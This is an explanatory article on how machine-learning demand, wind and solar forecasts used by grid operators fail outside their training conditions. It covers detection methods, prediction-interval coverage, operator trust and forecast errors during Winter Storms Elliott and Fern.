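# Teaching Grid Operators Where Machine-Learning Tools Fail

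## What is the operating envelope of a machine-learning tool in a grid control room?

In a grid control room, a small team of operators works in shifts around the clock to run a high-voltage electricity network. Some of the programs they use are machine-learning tools, whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in older software. These tools forecast how much electricity people will use and how much wind and solar farms will produce. Researchers are also building advisory tools, which recommend or rank actions and leave the decision to the operator.

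Machine-learning tools tend to work well in conditions like those in their training data and can fail in others, such as on the coldest morning in thirty years or when half a substation is out of service. The number on the screen looks much the same either way. Operators can learn to tell the two situations apart, but only if someone has first worked out the conditions in which the tool performs well.

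### From a forecast to a running power plant

A system operator is the organisation that runs a grid control room. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), one of the larger ones, handles about 1,250 generating units and 90% of the electric load in Texas, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption second by second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe). If it drops far enough, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage grows. The operator watches the frequency, the voltages and the flow on each major line through telemetry, the measurements that field equipment sends to the control room. The operator also tells plants to raise or lower their output,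 decides when maintenance crews can take a line out of service, and keeps enough spare generation ready to cover the sudden loss of a large plant.

Much of what that operator can do at six in the evening depends on decisions made the day before, because a large steam plant can take many hours to go from cold to full output. First, a demand model uses the weather forecast, the hour and the type of day to produce a day-ahead forecast, which predicts the next day's consumption hour by hour. Planners subtract the wind and solar output they expect and add a reserve for surprises. Scheduling software then searches for the cheapest set of plants that can cover the total, given how long each takes to start and how much power the lines can carry. Those plants are then told when to run.

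Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that the forecast peak is 60,000 megawatts (MW), expected wind and solar output is 15,000 MW and the reserve is 3,000 MW. Planners then schedule 48,000 MW of other plants, including the reserve. If demand reaches 64,000 MW, the reserve covers 3,000 MW of the 4,000 MW shortfall. The operator has to find the other 1,000 MW within hours or minutes from fast-starting plants, neighbouring grids or factories that accept payment to shut down. If those run out, the operator cuts off customers. A forecast that is too high does less harm, since it mostly wastes fuel.

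One utility has estimated what forecast errors can cost. DiGangi (2026), in *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting*, reported that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is bringing in AI tools for its weather and load forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, explained why in remarks included in the trade outlet Utility Dive's collection *AI in the Power Sector*. One degree of error in the temperature forecast can swing the utility's demand by about 100 MW, Wilson said, and buying emergency power on a freezing day can cost up to $100,000 an hour. For a 100 MW shortfall, that would be $1,000 per megawatt-hour, many times the normal wholesale price.

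### How a model learns from past data

The simplest demand model that ERCOT describes is a linear regression, a straight line fitted to past data. Engineers collect several years of records, each pairing the conditions of an hour (temperature, time of day) with the demand that followed. A program then "learns" from these records only in the sense that it adjusts the slope and height of the line until its predictions for those hours are as close as possible to the actual demand. The engineers keep some records out of this process and check the finished line against them.

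Larger models work on the same principle but can fit more complex patterns. A random forest combines the outputs of many flowcharts, each of which applies a series of if-then rules to the inputs. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers where the line has two, so it can follow curves and interactions that a line would miss. ERCOT classifies linear regression and random forests as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. A neural network that forecasts demand usually learns this way too. Reinforcement learning matters more for tools that recommend actions. In this method, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself according to a score.

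None of these methods gives the program any information about conditions missing from the records. Suppose a region's records cover ten winters in which the temperature never fell below −5 °C. The best line puts evening demand at 4,000 MW at 0 °C and adds 100 MW for each degree colder. On a −12 °C evening, the line gives 5,200 MW, but actual demand is 5,700 MW because heat pumps across the region have switched on their electric backup heaters, which they hardly ever did in those ten winters. The weather service had forecast −9 °C, so the day before, planners saw a demand forecast of only 4,900 MW.

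The forecast missed by 800 MW. Of that, 300 MW is input error, caused here by a wrong temperature, and a better weather forecast would remove it. The other 500 MW is response error, which remains even when the inputs are right because the model has the wrong relation between temperature and demand. The −12 °C reading is an out-of-distribution input, which means it is unlike the model's training data. A combination of inputs can also be out of distribution even if each input is ordinary. For example, hot days and March days are both common, but a hot day in March may be new to the model. Statistical tests can flag some out-of-distribution inputs.

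### Tools at work and tools on trial

Demand forecasting is an established use of machine learning at utilities. Utilities already run deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) for load and weather forecasts, according to Utility Dive, and Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, listed demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as current applications in October 2026. Santee Cooper is also adopting machine learning for the weather forecasts that feed its load forecasts. These used to come from traditional meteorological models, which calculate the weather from physics, whereas Google's WeatherNext 2 infers it from patterns in past weather. Google is also helping the utility build a custom model that accounts for two man-made lakes large enough to have their own microclimate. Wilson expects savings of millions of dollars a year, but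 the project is just starting and the savings have not yet been measured. The weather model and the load forecast that relies on it each have their own unfamiliar conditions.

Wind and solar forecasts work in much the same way, turning predicted wind speed or cloud cover into predicted output. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* lists them among five use cases that a working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, chose for their maturity and the interest they attract. The other four are dynamic security assessment, congestion management, alarm handling and the visual inspection of equipment. Dynamic security assessment determines whether the grid would stay stable if a given line or generator failed in the next moment. The traditional method simulates each possible failure, which takes time, while a model trained on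 thousands of finished simulations estimates the answer almost at once. Congestion management keeps the flow on each line below its limit by changing which plants run or how the network is connected. CIGRE writes that all five "are or can be used" in an operator's workflow, so the list does not show that control rooms depend on these tools today.

ERCOT distinguishes more clearly between current and future uses of machine learning. In August 2025 it listed two current uses. One tool forecasts how much charge grid batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, and the other detects anomalies in market prices. In the same document, ERCOT said only that machine learning "can" provide real-time recommendations to operators.

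Tools that recommend actions are mostly still at the research stage elsewhere too. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of system operators, describes automated decision support as the subject of "research scoping work". NREL, a US national energy laboratory, has worked on eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that in July 2026 the US Department of Energy was funding the development of tools to support operators in real time. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, wrote about its own experiments in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), saying that the potential is enormous but "will not be fully realized overnight".

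Poor record-keeping is one reason these tools are not used more widely. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such utilities will also struggle to identify the conditions in which their tools failed, and operators need that information.

### The envelope

The operating envelope of a tool is the range of conditions in which someone has shown it to perform to a stated accuracy. The envelope depends on the accuracy required. For example, a demand forecast may stay within 5% of actual demand down to −10 °C but within 2% only down to 0 °C, so its envelope is smaller for a planner who needs the error to stay within 2%. Untested conditions lie outside the envelope. The tool may perform well in them, but nobody has shown that it does, so an operator should treat its output there as unverified.

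A failure condition is a recognisable circumstance in which the tool is known to perform worse than usual. It also lies outside the envelope, but the operator is better placed because experience or testing has revealed the problem and perhaps its direction. For example, operators can be taught that a forecast runs low when it is colder than −5 °C. If the tool errs whenever some internal quantity crosses a threshold that no screen displays, knowing this may help its developer, but it doesn't help the person on shift, who can't tell when it happens.

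Average accuracy is the figure people quote most readily, but it is a poor guide to a tool's operating envelope. A forecast that misses by 2% on 355 days of the year and by 12% on the ten coldest would have an average error of about 2.3%. That looks excellent, but the grid has the least spare capacity on those ten days. Finding the envelope requires sorting the errors by condition before averaging them, and rare conditions provide few errors to sort.

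A software tool's operating envelope is easy to confuse with the operating limits of the physical grid. The grid's limits include the current a line can carry before it overheats and sags, the voltage range that equipment tolerates, and the transfers beyond which generators lose step with one another. On a quiet spring holiday, every line may be far below its limit while the demand forecast is well outside its envelope, because the model was trained on few such days. The grid may be near its limits on a hot August afternoon, yet the forecast may be as good as it ever gets because such days are common in the training data.

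The other source of confusion is the term "dynamic operating envelope", which Australian network companies in particular use. It means the range of power that a customer's rooftop solar panels or battery may export or import at a given time. The company changes this range through the day to suit conditions on the local wires. The range is unrelated to a model's accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

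An operating envelope is useful in practice only if it changes what operators do, and psychologists who study automation distinguish what people do with a machine from how they feel about it. Lee and See's heavily cited review, *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow.

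Circumstances often keep operators from relying on a tool as much or as little as they trust it. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to start it up. Another may doubt a forecast but follow it because the shift is too busy to work out an alternative. Workload and operators' confidence in their own judgement both affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a course that changes what operators say about a tool in a questionnaire may not change what they do in a cold snap.

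Operators can over-rely on a tool, following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for much the same errors. Their example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automated controllers, refusing to use them and losing much of the benefit. Lee and See also point out that reliance comes in degrees. In a control room, a planner who accepts a demand forecast but schedules an extra 500 MW as a precaution relies on the forecast partly.

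Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Two of their other terms also bear directly on operating envelopes. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. A planner might believe that the demand forecast in the previous example is good to about 2%. That belief is almost exactly right over the year, but on the ten coldest days the tool performs worse while the planner's trust stays the same, so the belief is wrong by a factor of six. For training, calibration therefore means matching a person's trust in the tool to its reliability in each condition.

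### Whether operators know what they are using

Operators' own answers would be weak evidence of whether they know the limits of their tools. An operator may expect to notice a bad forecast, but only a test with actual bad forecasts could show whether that confidence is justified.

A planner could use a forecast for years without knowing that machine learning produces it, since it may arrive from an outside supplier as a row of hourly figures. That planner has no particular reason to ask what data the model learned from or whether today resembles those data, and would probably report in a survey that the control room uses no machine learning. Surveys may therefore undercount deployment. This caution applies to the survey behind CIGRE's work, conducted in late 2022 and early 2023, which reached 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in 26 countries.

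Regulators have since begun to ask utilities directly about AI, starting with Arizona's. In the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (March 2026), the commissioner asked utilities to describe their use of AI, including in planning and forecasting, and promised a workshop before the end of the year.

New York went further on 17 September 2026, when its Public Service Commission required electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, and their policies for them, within 60 days, by mid-November. The commission will compare these filings with accepted governance frameworks. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, called this an audit, but so far it is an inquiry at its first step. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report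 their AI use* (2026), utilities must also state whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI, and must report twice a year.

The commission's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people have set. An ordinary demand forecast easily fits this definition, so a utility that did not know what was inside its forecasting product now has to find out. The commission's list of risks, as quoted by Utility Dive, includes "functional brittleness", a term that fits what happens to a tool at the edge of its operating envelope.

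It is less certain how much the inventories will reveal about control rooms. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) names facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. Much of the state's day-ahead scheduling takes place at the New York Independent System Operator, whose markets federal regulators oversee, and the filings may leave it out. None of the news accounts mentions a request for accuracy figures under different conditions, so a utility could answer in full by naming every model it runs, without stating the operating envelope of any.

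## How can anyone tell that an input lies outside what the tool learned?

A forecast looks the same on familiar and unfamiliar days, so a warning has to come from comparing today's inputs with the training data or from a record of the model's past errors. Engineers can produce such a warning in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

### Inside the data and beyond it

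A model interpolates when it predicts for conditions that lie between cases in its training data, and extrapolates when it predicts for conditions beyond them. Suppose the records include demand on hundreds of evenings at 3 °C and at 5 °C but none at 4 °C. Any smooth curve that fits the data on both sides has to pass close to the right demand at 4 °C. But if the records stop at −5 °C, a straight line, a curve that steepens and a curve that levels off can all fit them equally well and still differ by hundreds of megawatts at −12 °C.

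The type of model largely determines which of these paths the forecast follows. In a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, each flowchart can give only the answers stored at its ends. If a flowchart's coldest rule tests whether the temperature is below −4 °C, every colder evening gets the same stored answer, and the forecast stays flat while demand keeps rising. The review *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls this the main weakness of tree ensembles. In solar forecasting, it causes trouble when an owner extends a plant, the panels degrade or new weather arrives.

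A linear model continues its slope forever. Many neural networks do much the same far enough from the data, because they consist of units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The slope there depends on what the network fitted near the edge of the data.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) showed both behaviours in one test. They trained models to predict the heating needs of buildings with a glazing ratio (a measure of window area) of up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. The true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A group of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5.

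That result makes neural networks look better than they did across the benchmark's seven engineering datasets, where the two worst point predictions outside the training conditions came from neural methods, with errors about twice those of the best tree-based method. Extending a trend beyond the training data helps only if demand keeps following it. On a cold night, electric backup heaters can make demand rise faster than the trend predicts. On a very hot afternoon, demand may level off once every air conditioner is running at full power, and the prediction will be too high. An operator who knows the model type can therefore guess the direction of the error in some cases (a tree ensemble will probably underestimate demand in record cold), but not its size.

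### What the average leaves out

A tool can have a lower average error and still be much less accurate on rare days. Suppose a forecast misses by 2% on 99% of days and by 8% on the rest, for an average error of 2.06%. A rival product misses by 1.9% on ordinary days and by 16% on the rare ones, for an average of 2.04%. A buyer who compares averages would choose the rival, although its error is twice as large on the three or four rare days of the year.

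More careful standard testing does not solve this. Developers commonly hold back a random part of their data and test the model on that, but the held-back days come from the same winters as the training days, so the test measures how well the model interpolates. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on familiar data and checked whether the gains carried over to new data. They compared the two sets of gains using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.33 for new data from familiar conditions and 0.04 for data from conditions outside the training data.

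The most direct remedy is to sort past errors by temperature band, season or wind speed. This assumes that the engineer chose the right groups, that each group contains enough days, and that future days in a group will resemble past ones. The second assumption usually fails first. If a condition occurs on 1% of days, thirty examples take about eight years to collect, and by then customers have bought different heating. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes extreme-weather demand data as both rare and irregular, so the few examples on record may have little in common.

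### Checking the inputs

An input check can raise a warning before anyone knows the outcome. The simplest check records the range of each input in the training data and flags any new value outside it.

In *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting*, Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues (2025) flagged unfamiliar weather when forecasting household demand in Ontario. They calculated the 5th and 95th percentiles of hourly temperature and precipitation over five years, then flagged any 24-hour period in the following year with more than half its hours outside those limits. Their best model's average error for Toronto rose from 4.3% in ordinary testing to 5.7% in the flagged periods. For Ottawa it rose from 5.1% to 6.2%.

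The error grew more in megawatt-hours, which is what an operator has to cover, because demand tends to be higher in extreme weather. Toronto's average hourly error rose by about 65% and Ottawa's by 54%. But another type of network, given the same inputs, had a slightly lower percentage error for Ottawa in the flagged periods than in ordinary testing, so a flag did not always mean a worse forecast.

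The comparison is rough, because the ordinary figures average six test periods while the flagged ones come from a single year and retrained models. The models also used the past week's weather but no forecast for the next day, so some of the extra error may come from sudden changes rather than unfamiliar conditions. The temperature limits were set so that about a tenth of the training hours fall outside them, which means most of the flagged weather was rare rather than new, and errors in record cold could be much larger.

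Range checks also work poorly when a model has many inputs. If twenty inputs vary independently and each has limits at its 5th and 95th percentiles, at least one will be outside its limits 88% of the time. Wider limits fix this but miss more unusual inputs. Separate limits also can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to catch such combinations. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data, taking into account how the inputs usually move together. Here is an invented example. A demand model uses the temperatures of two neighbouring zones. After adjustment for the season, each has a standard deviation of 4 °C (the typical size of a departure from normal), and the correlation between them is 0.9, so when one zone is warm the other nearly always is too. Call the two readings *a* and *b*, both counted in standard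 deviations from normal, and the correlation ρ. The squared distance is then

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

On Monday both zones are 8 °C warmer than normal, so *a* and *b* are both 2. The top line is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8, the bottom line is 0.19, and the squared distance is about 4.2. On Tuesday a weather front lies between the zones, and one is 8 °C warmer than normal while the other is 8 °C colder, so *b* is −2. The middle term becomes positive, which raises the top line to 15.2 and the squared distance to 80.

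Each of Tuesday's readings is ordinary on its own, since a zone is that warm or warmer on about eight days a year, but the 16 °C gap between them is extraordinary. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the zones has a standard deviation of only about 1.8 °C, and Tuesday's gap is nine times that. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, about one day in eight is at least as far from average as Monday, while a day like Tuesday should essentially never happen.

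The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training data form a single, roughly oval cloud. If winter and summer days form two separate clouds, the centre lies in the nearly empty space between them, and an odd day that falls there would look typical. Calculating the distance separately for each season helps. With hundreds of inputs, the correlations become hard to estimate, so some researchers compress the inputs first. The forecasting method in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a neural network, then measures the distance and declines to forecast when it is too large. Work outside the energy sector supports looking at inputs jointly. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) studied a model that predicts how long computing jobs take and concluded that "isolated feature monitoring is inadequate" for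 catching the inputs on which the model failed.

A large distance shows that a day is unusual, but the forecast may still be right. Tuesday's forecast will be poor if the demand model learned to use one zone's temperature as a stand-in for both, but fine if it weighs the two zones sensibly. Besides weather, a grid topology missing from the training data or a gap in the telemetry can produce unfamiliar inputs.

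The opposite failure is harder to guard against, because the inputs can look familiar while their relation to the output has changed. For one of their datasets, from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street, Lawal and colleagues trained models on the months before December and tested them on the following winter. No more than 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but the cold season and the ageing of the sensor had changed what a given reading meant, and the models' accuracy fell. The same thing happens on a grid when thousands of households install heat pumps. A 0 °C evening is still within the range of the training data, but demand at that temperature is now different. Operators can detect this kind of response error only by continually comparing forecasts with outcomes.

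### Asking several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same task, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and see how far their forecasts differ. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (Gangwar, Bains and Brahma, 2026) does this with seven tree-based models and treats the spread of their forecasts as a measure of uncertainty.

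The method can fail because models may agree even where they have no data. Tree ensembles trained on similar records level off at similar values outside the range of those records, so they can agree closely on the same wrong answer. Neural networks can all continue the same mistaken trend. Lawal and colleagues tested five neural networks outside their training conditions and found that the group's intervals tended to be wider when its errors were larger (the median rank correlation was 0.65), but were too narrow overall. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 60% of the time. An operator could reasonably use this disagreement to tell a riskier day from a safer one, but not to decide how many megawatts of reserve to hold.

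### What a 90% interval promises

Many forecasting tools show a band around the forecast. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids, has pointed out that a model's confidence interval usually assumes that new data resemble the training data. Software typically computes the band from the scatter of past errors. If nearly all past errors in the region whose records stopped at −5 °C were within 150 MW, then at −12 °C the line gives 5,200 MW with a band from 5,050 to 5,350 MW. Actual demand is 5,700 MW. The band is no wider than on a mild evening because the past errors include none from evenings when the backup heaters came on.

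Conformal prediction is a popular way to build bands with a firmer guarantee. It works with any forecasting model, even an inaccurate one, and doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve. An engineer sets aside, say, 99 past days that the model did not train on, calculates the size of the forecast error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error becomes the half-width of the band. If the new day is the same sort of day as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th.

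The guarantee behind conformal prediction bands requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Grid data routinely violate this condition, because hot days tend to cluster and demand changes from year to year. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) proves that the bands can still come close to their target coverage when each observation depends on earlier ones. But the proof requires the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so it doesn't apply after a lasting change in how people use electricity.

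The guarantee is also an average over all days, so it can hide a group of days on which the band fails, as an average error can. A band that contains the outcome on 329 days of the year and misses on the 36 hardest still meets its 90% guarantee.

Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods, aiming for bands that contain 95% of outcomes. On new data from familiar conditions, the conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. In conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, the average fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always give an answer. Gaussian processes, whose bands widen with distance from the training data, had the highest figures, but some of their bands were too wide to be useful. On one dataset, the bands contained every outcome because they were twice as wide as the entire range of possible values.

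The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one, and returns an infinitely wide band when there are too few of them. One of the seven datasets covers a gas-fired power plant, with the models trained on the coolest three quarters of hours and tested on the hottest quarter. The method returned infinite bands for 95% of the test hours, and its bands for the rest contained 93% of the outcomes. The infinite bands avoid false confidence, but a control room that bought the tool for heatwaves would need a fallback for nearly all of those hours.

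### Bands for wind and demand

Research on actual grid forecasts finds the same weakness and some partial fixes. In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) tested six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. For day-ahead forecasts, conformal calibration brought the bands close to their 90% target overall, but several methods' bands were too wide in light winds and too narrow in strong ones, and these errors cancelled out in the overall figure. When Somers calibrated separately for light, medium and strong forecast winds, the bands contained 87–92% of outcomes in strong winds and were 2–4% narrower on average across all winds.

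Sorting by forecast wind works only if the wind forecast is right. In 16% of the periods when the wind was strong, the weather model had predicted medium wind. In those periods, the bands contained only about 55% of outcomes, whichever calibration Somers used. An input check would probably have missed this input error, because a medium wind speed is nearly the most familiar input. In strong winds, most of the energy outside the bands was above them, so the error was typically a surplus.

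Gangwar and colleagues also calibrate by group, using the hour of the day for sunlight and the level of disagreement among their models for wind speed. They report coverage close to the target at four sites, from Phoenix to Cape Town. When a group has fewer than 30 past cases, their method sensibly uses the threshold for all groups together. But a group of extremely cold days would probably be that small, so under the same rule those days would not get their own threshold.

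A program can keep adjusting the band to recent results instead of sorting past data. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows the benefit. About 61% of the training period came before a rise in computing use in mid-May, and on later data a tree-based model's 90% bands contained only 82%, 74% and 63% of outcomes in three forecasting tasks. Continual correction raised all three figures to 87–88%. A neural network's bands contained about 88% on the same tasks without correction, so the low coverage was partly due to the choice of model.

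Such corrections take time. In one common scheme, the program widens the band a little after each miss and narrows it by a ninth as much after each success. With a typical step size and one check a day, it would take ten misses in a row to widen a 90% band to a 99% band, and most cold snaps are over by then. The scheme's mathematical guarantee, which *EnergyMamba* (2026) sets out for a model of energy consumption, covers the average miss rate over an unlimited future, not any particular day. For the wind farms, Somers found that even the best adaptive rule, chosen in hindsight, improved a combined score for width and misses by 3.5% for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and made it 1% worse for forecasts 24 hours ahead.

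The most optimistic result comes from Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. They used data from PJM, ERCOT and three European countries to test a neural network with built-in randomness, which produces many slightly different demand forecasts. Its 90% bands contained 89.6% of outcomes in heatwaves and 90.1% in cold snaps, against 65% and 67% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network is a weak baseline because it is designed to give a single number with no measure of uncertainty. The preprint's literature review also contains a nonsensical mention of "video cards", so the figures should be treated with caution until another group reproduces them.

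### How often a warning is right

Any of these measures can trigger a warning. A hypothetical detector might catch 80% of unfamiliar days and raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. In the two-zone example, setting the alarm at a squared distance of 6 would give that 5% false-alarm rate.

Suppose 5 days a year are unfamiliar. The detector flags 4 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 360 days, which is 18. An operator who follows up all 22 warnings will find nothing unusual in 18 of them, or about four in five, even though the detector is working as specified.

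The flag still changes the estimated chance that a day is unfamiliar, from 1.4% before anyone looks at the detector to 18% if the light is on and 0.3% if it is off. An 18% chance justifies a second look at the forecast or a call to the weather desk, but hardly the cost of starting a large power plant every time. If a stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, the operator would see six or seven warnings a year and about 45% of them would be right, but 2 of the 5 unfamiliar days would pass without a warning.

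The detection rate is hard to estimate precisely. After three years, operators would have seen 15 unfamiliar days. If the detector caught 12 of them, its measured rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 96%.

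## Where do forecasts fail in extreme weather?

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott pushed Arctic air across most of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, and nearly every large grid operator in its path underestimated demand. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought similar cold to much of the same area, and two of the same operators overestimated demand. Anyone at those two who had learned from Elliott to expect low forecasts would have been wrong during Fern.

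### Elliott: too little demand

The National Weather Service warned of Winter Storm Elliott's cold on 14 December, more than a week ahead, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), the official investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC. Many operators aim to keep their demand forecasts within about 3% of actual demand, and PJM's daily peak forecast missed that target only once between 1 and 23 December.

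The table compares forecasts with actual peaks and gives each error as a percentage of actual demand. The PJM figures come from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Most of the others come from S&P Global (2023), which also collected the operators' explanations. MISO runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, and SPP runs it in the central plains.

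| Operator | Day | Forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% |
| PJM | 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| ERCOT | 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | 4% |
| SPP | 22 December | 43,000–44,000 (early forecast) | 47,157 | 7–9% |

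All the forecasts are day-ahead except SPP's, which SPP (2023) describes as the initial output of its seven-day tools. An SPP spokesperson said its peak forecasts for the storm were off by 9%. At least one operator did worse, with a day-ahead forecast for 23 December that was 11.6% too low, according to Power Magazine's report on the official investigation.

Forecasts made several days ahead had larger errors. On 20 December, ERCOT forecast demand of 47,961 MW for the morning of Christmas Day, 21% below the actual 60,870 MW (ERCOT, 2023).

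Accounts of PJM's peak on 23 December differ. S&P Global, citing a spokesperson, put it at roughly 140,500 MW and called this 8% above a forecast of 127,000 MW, but 140,500 is 10.6% above 127,000. In January 2023, Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* also put demand 10% above the forecast, so the higher figure looks like an early estimate that PJM later revised. S&P Global gives no breakdown of it.

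PJM's own report puts the peak at 136,010 MW, which includes both the demand that the grid served and demand response, the consumption that customers gave up at PJM's request. PJM estimates the demand response at about 1,100 MW, so the grid supplied roughly 134,900 MW. *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, a consultant's critique of PJM (Sotkiewicz, 2023), divides the peak into 134,699 MW of load and 1,500 MW of demand response, nearly the same total. The total is the fairer test of the forecast, because cuts that PJM ordered on the day should not count as a success for the model.

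Power plant outages were a bigger problem for PJM than its 9,000 MW forecast error, which was about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. PJM had gone into 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity, some 30,000 MW more than the forecast peak, but by the next morning about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. PJM had also called for 4,336 MW of demand response on the evening of the 23rd and received about a quarter of it. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but several utilities to its south had to cut more than 5,400 MW in all.

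### Why the forecasts ran low

ERCOT's error is the least useful for learning how forecasts fail in cold weather, because ERCOT attributes most of it to a software update that subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice. There was also input error, as the front reached the major Texas cities several hours early and the temperature fell further than predicted.

MISO searched its past Decembers and found "zero days that came close to matching the expected temperatures" for December 23. Because those temperatures were in the weather forecast, a simple range check against December data could have raised a warning before the storm arrived, but it would not have shown how many megawatts to add.

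According to SPP, its models use wind chill as an input, and the wind chill went beyond anything in their training data. Earlier cold spells had also come with heavy snow, which may have held demand down, perhaps because businesses closed. A model trained on those spells would underestimate demand in a dry storm like Elliott. Both problems are sources of response error. There was also input error, because the weather arrived faster and colder than forecast.

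New England's operator predicted its peak almost exactly. A spokesperson could not give a definite reason but noted that New Englanders depend less on electric heating, and that their Christmas Eve may have been closer to normal than other regions' coldest days. The same storm could therefore fall within the range of conditions that one model handles reliably but outside that range for another.

PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. It said in a statement that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23", meaning a steep temperature drop during a holiday weekend. The temperature fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, and the next largest drop since January 2014 on a list by PJM (2023) was 22 °F. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, before the training period. The training data included holidays and weekends, but their combination with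 such a large drop was out of distribution.

PJM's staff also adjust the models' output, and in this storm their adjustments probably made the forecast worse. The models had tended to forecast too much demand at holidays, so in recent years the team had strengthened its corrections for this. On 23 December, while the team was preparing the next day's forecast, demand was running below that day's forecast. The team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so. Its forecast for 24 December fell from a preliminary 124,000 MW to a final 121,723 MW. Actual demand was more than 9,000 MW above the final forecast.

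The extreme cold was still moving across PJM's territory on the 23rd, so the team was using an error from before the front to correct a forecast for after it. According to Sotkiewicz, the forecast for 8 a.m. on the 24th was 119,745 MW early on the 23rd and had risen by only about 400 MW by 5:45 p.m. It reached 126,155 MW by 11:45 p.m., but by then it was too late to start a plant that needs a day's notice.

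Sotkiewicz disputes the idea that nothing in PJM's history resembled the storm. On 30 January 2014, a day he considers comparable in temperature, demand peaked at 136,437 MW, within 0.5% of the peak on 23 December. He advises forecasters to look for similar weather, regardless of the date. But one comparable day is easy to find in hindsight, and PJM has a reason to train on recent data, since rooftop solar, data centres and new appliances keep changing how demand responds to temperature. Old cold days may be more useful for checking the forecast than for training the model. A planner who compared the 127,000 MW forecast with the 2014 peak would at least have had to explain the difference.

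### Fern: too much demand

In January 2026 PJM's forecast of the daily peak was off by an average of 1.87%. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists four days on which it missed by more than 3%. On 12 January the forecast was 3.56% too low because the weather was colder than predicted. On the other three days it was too high.

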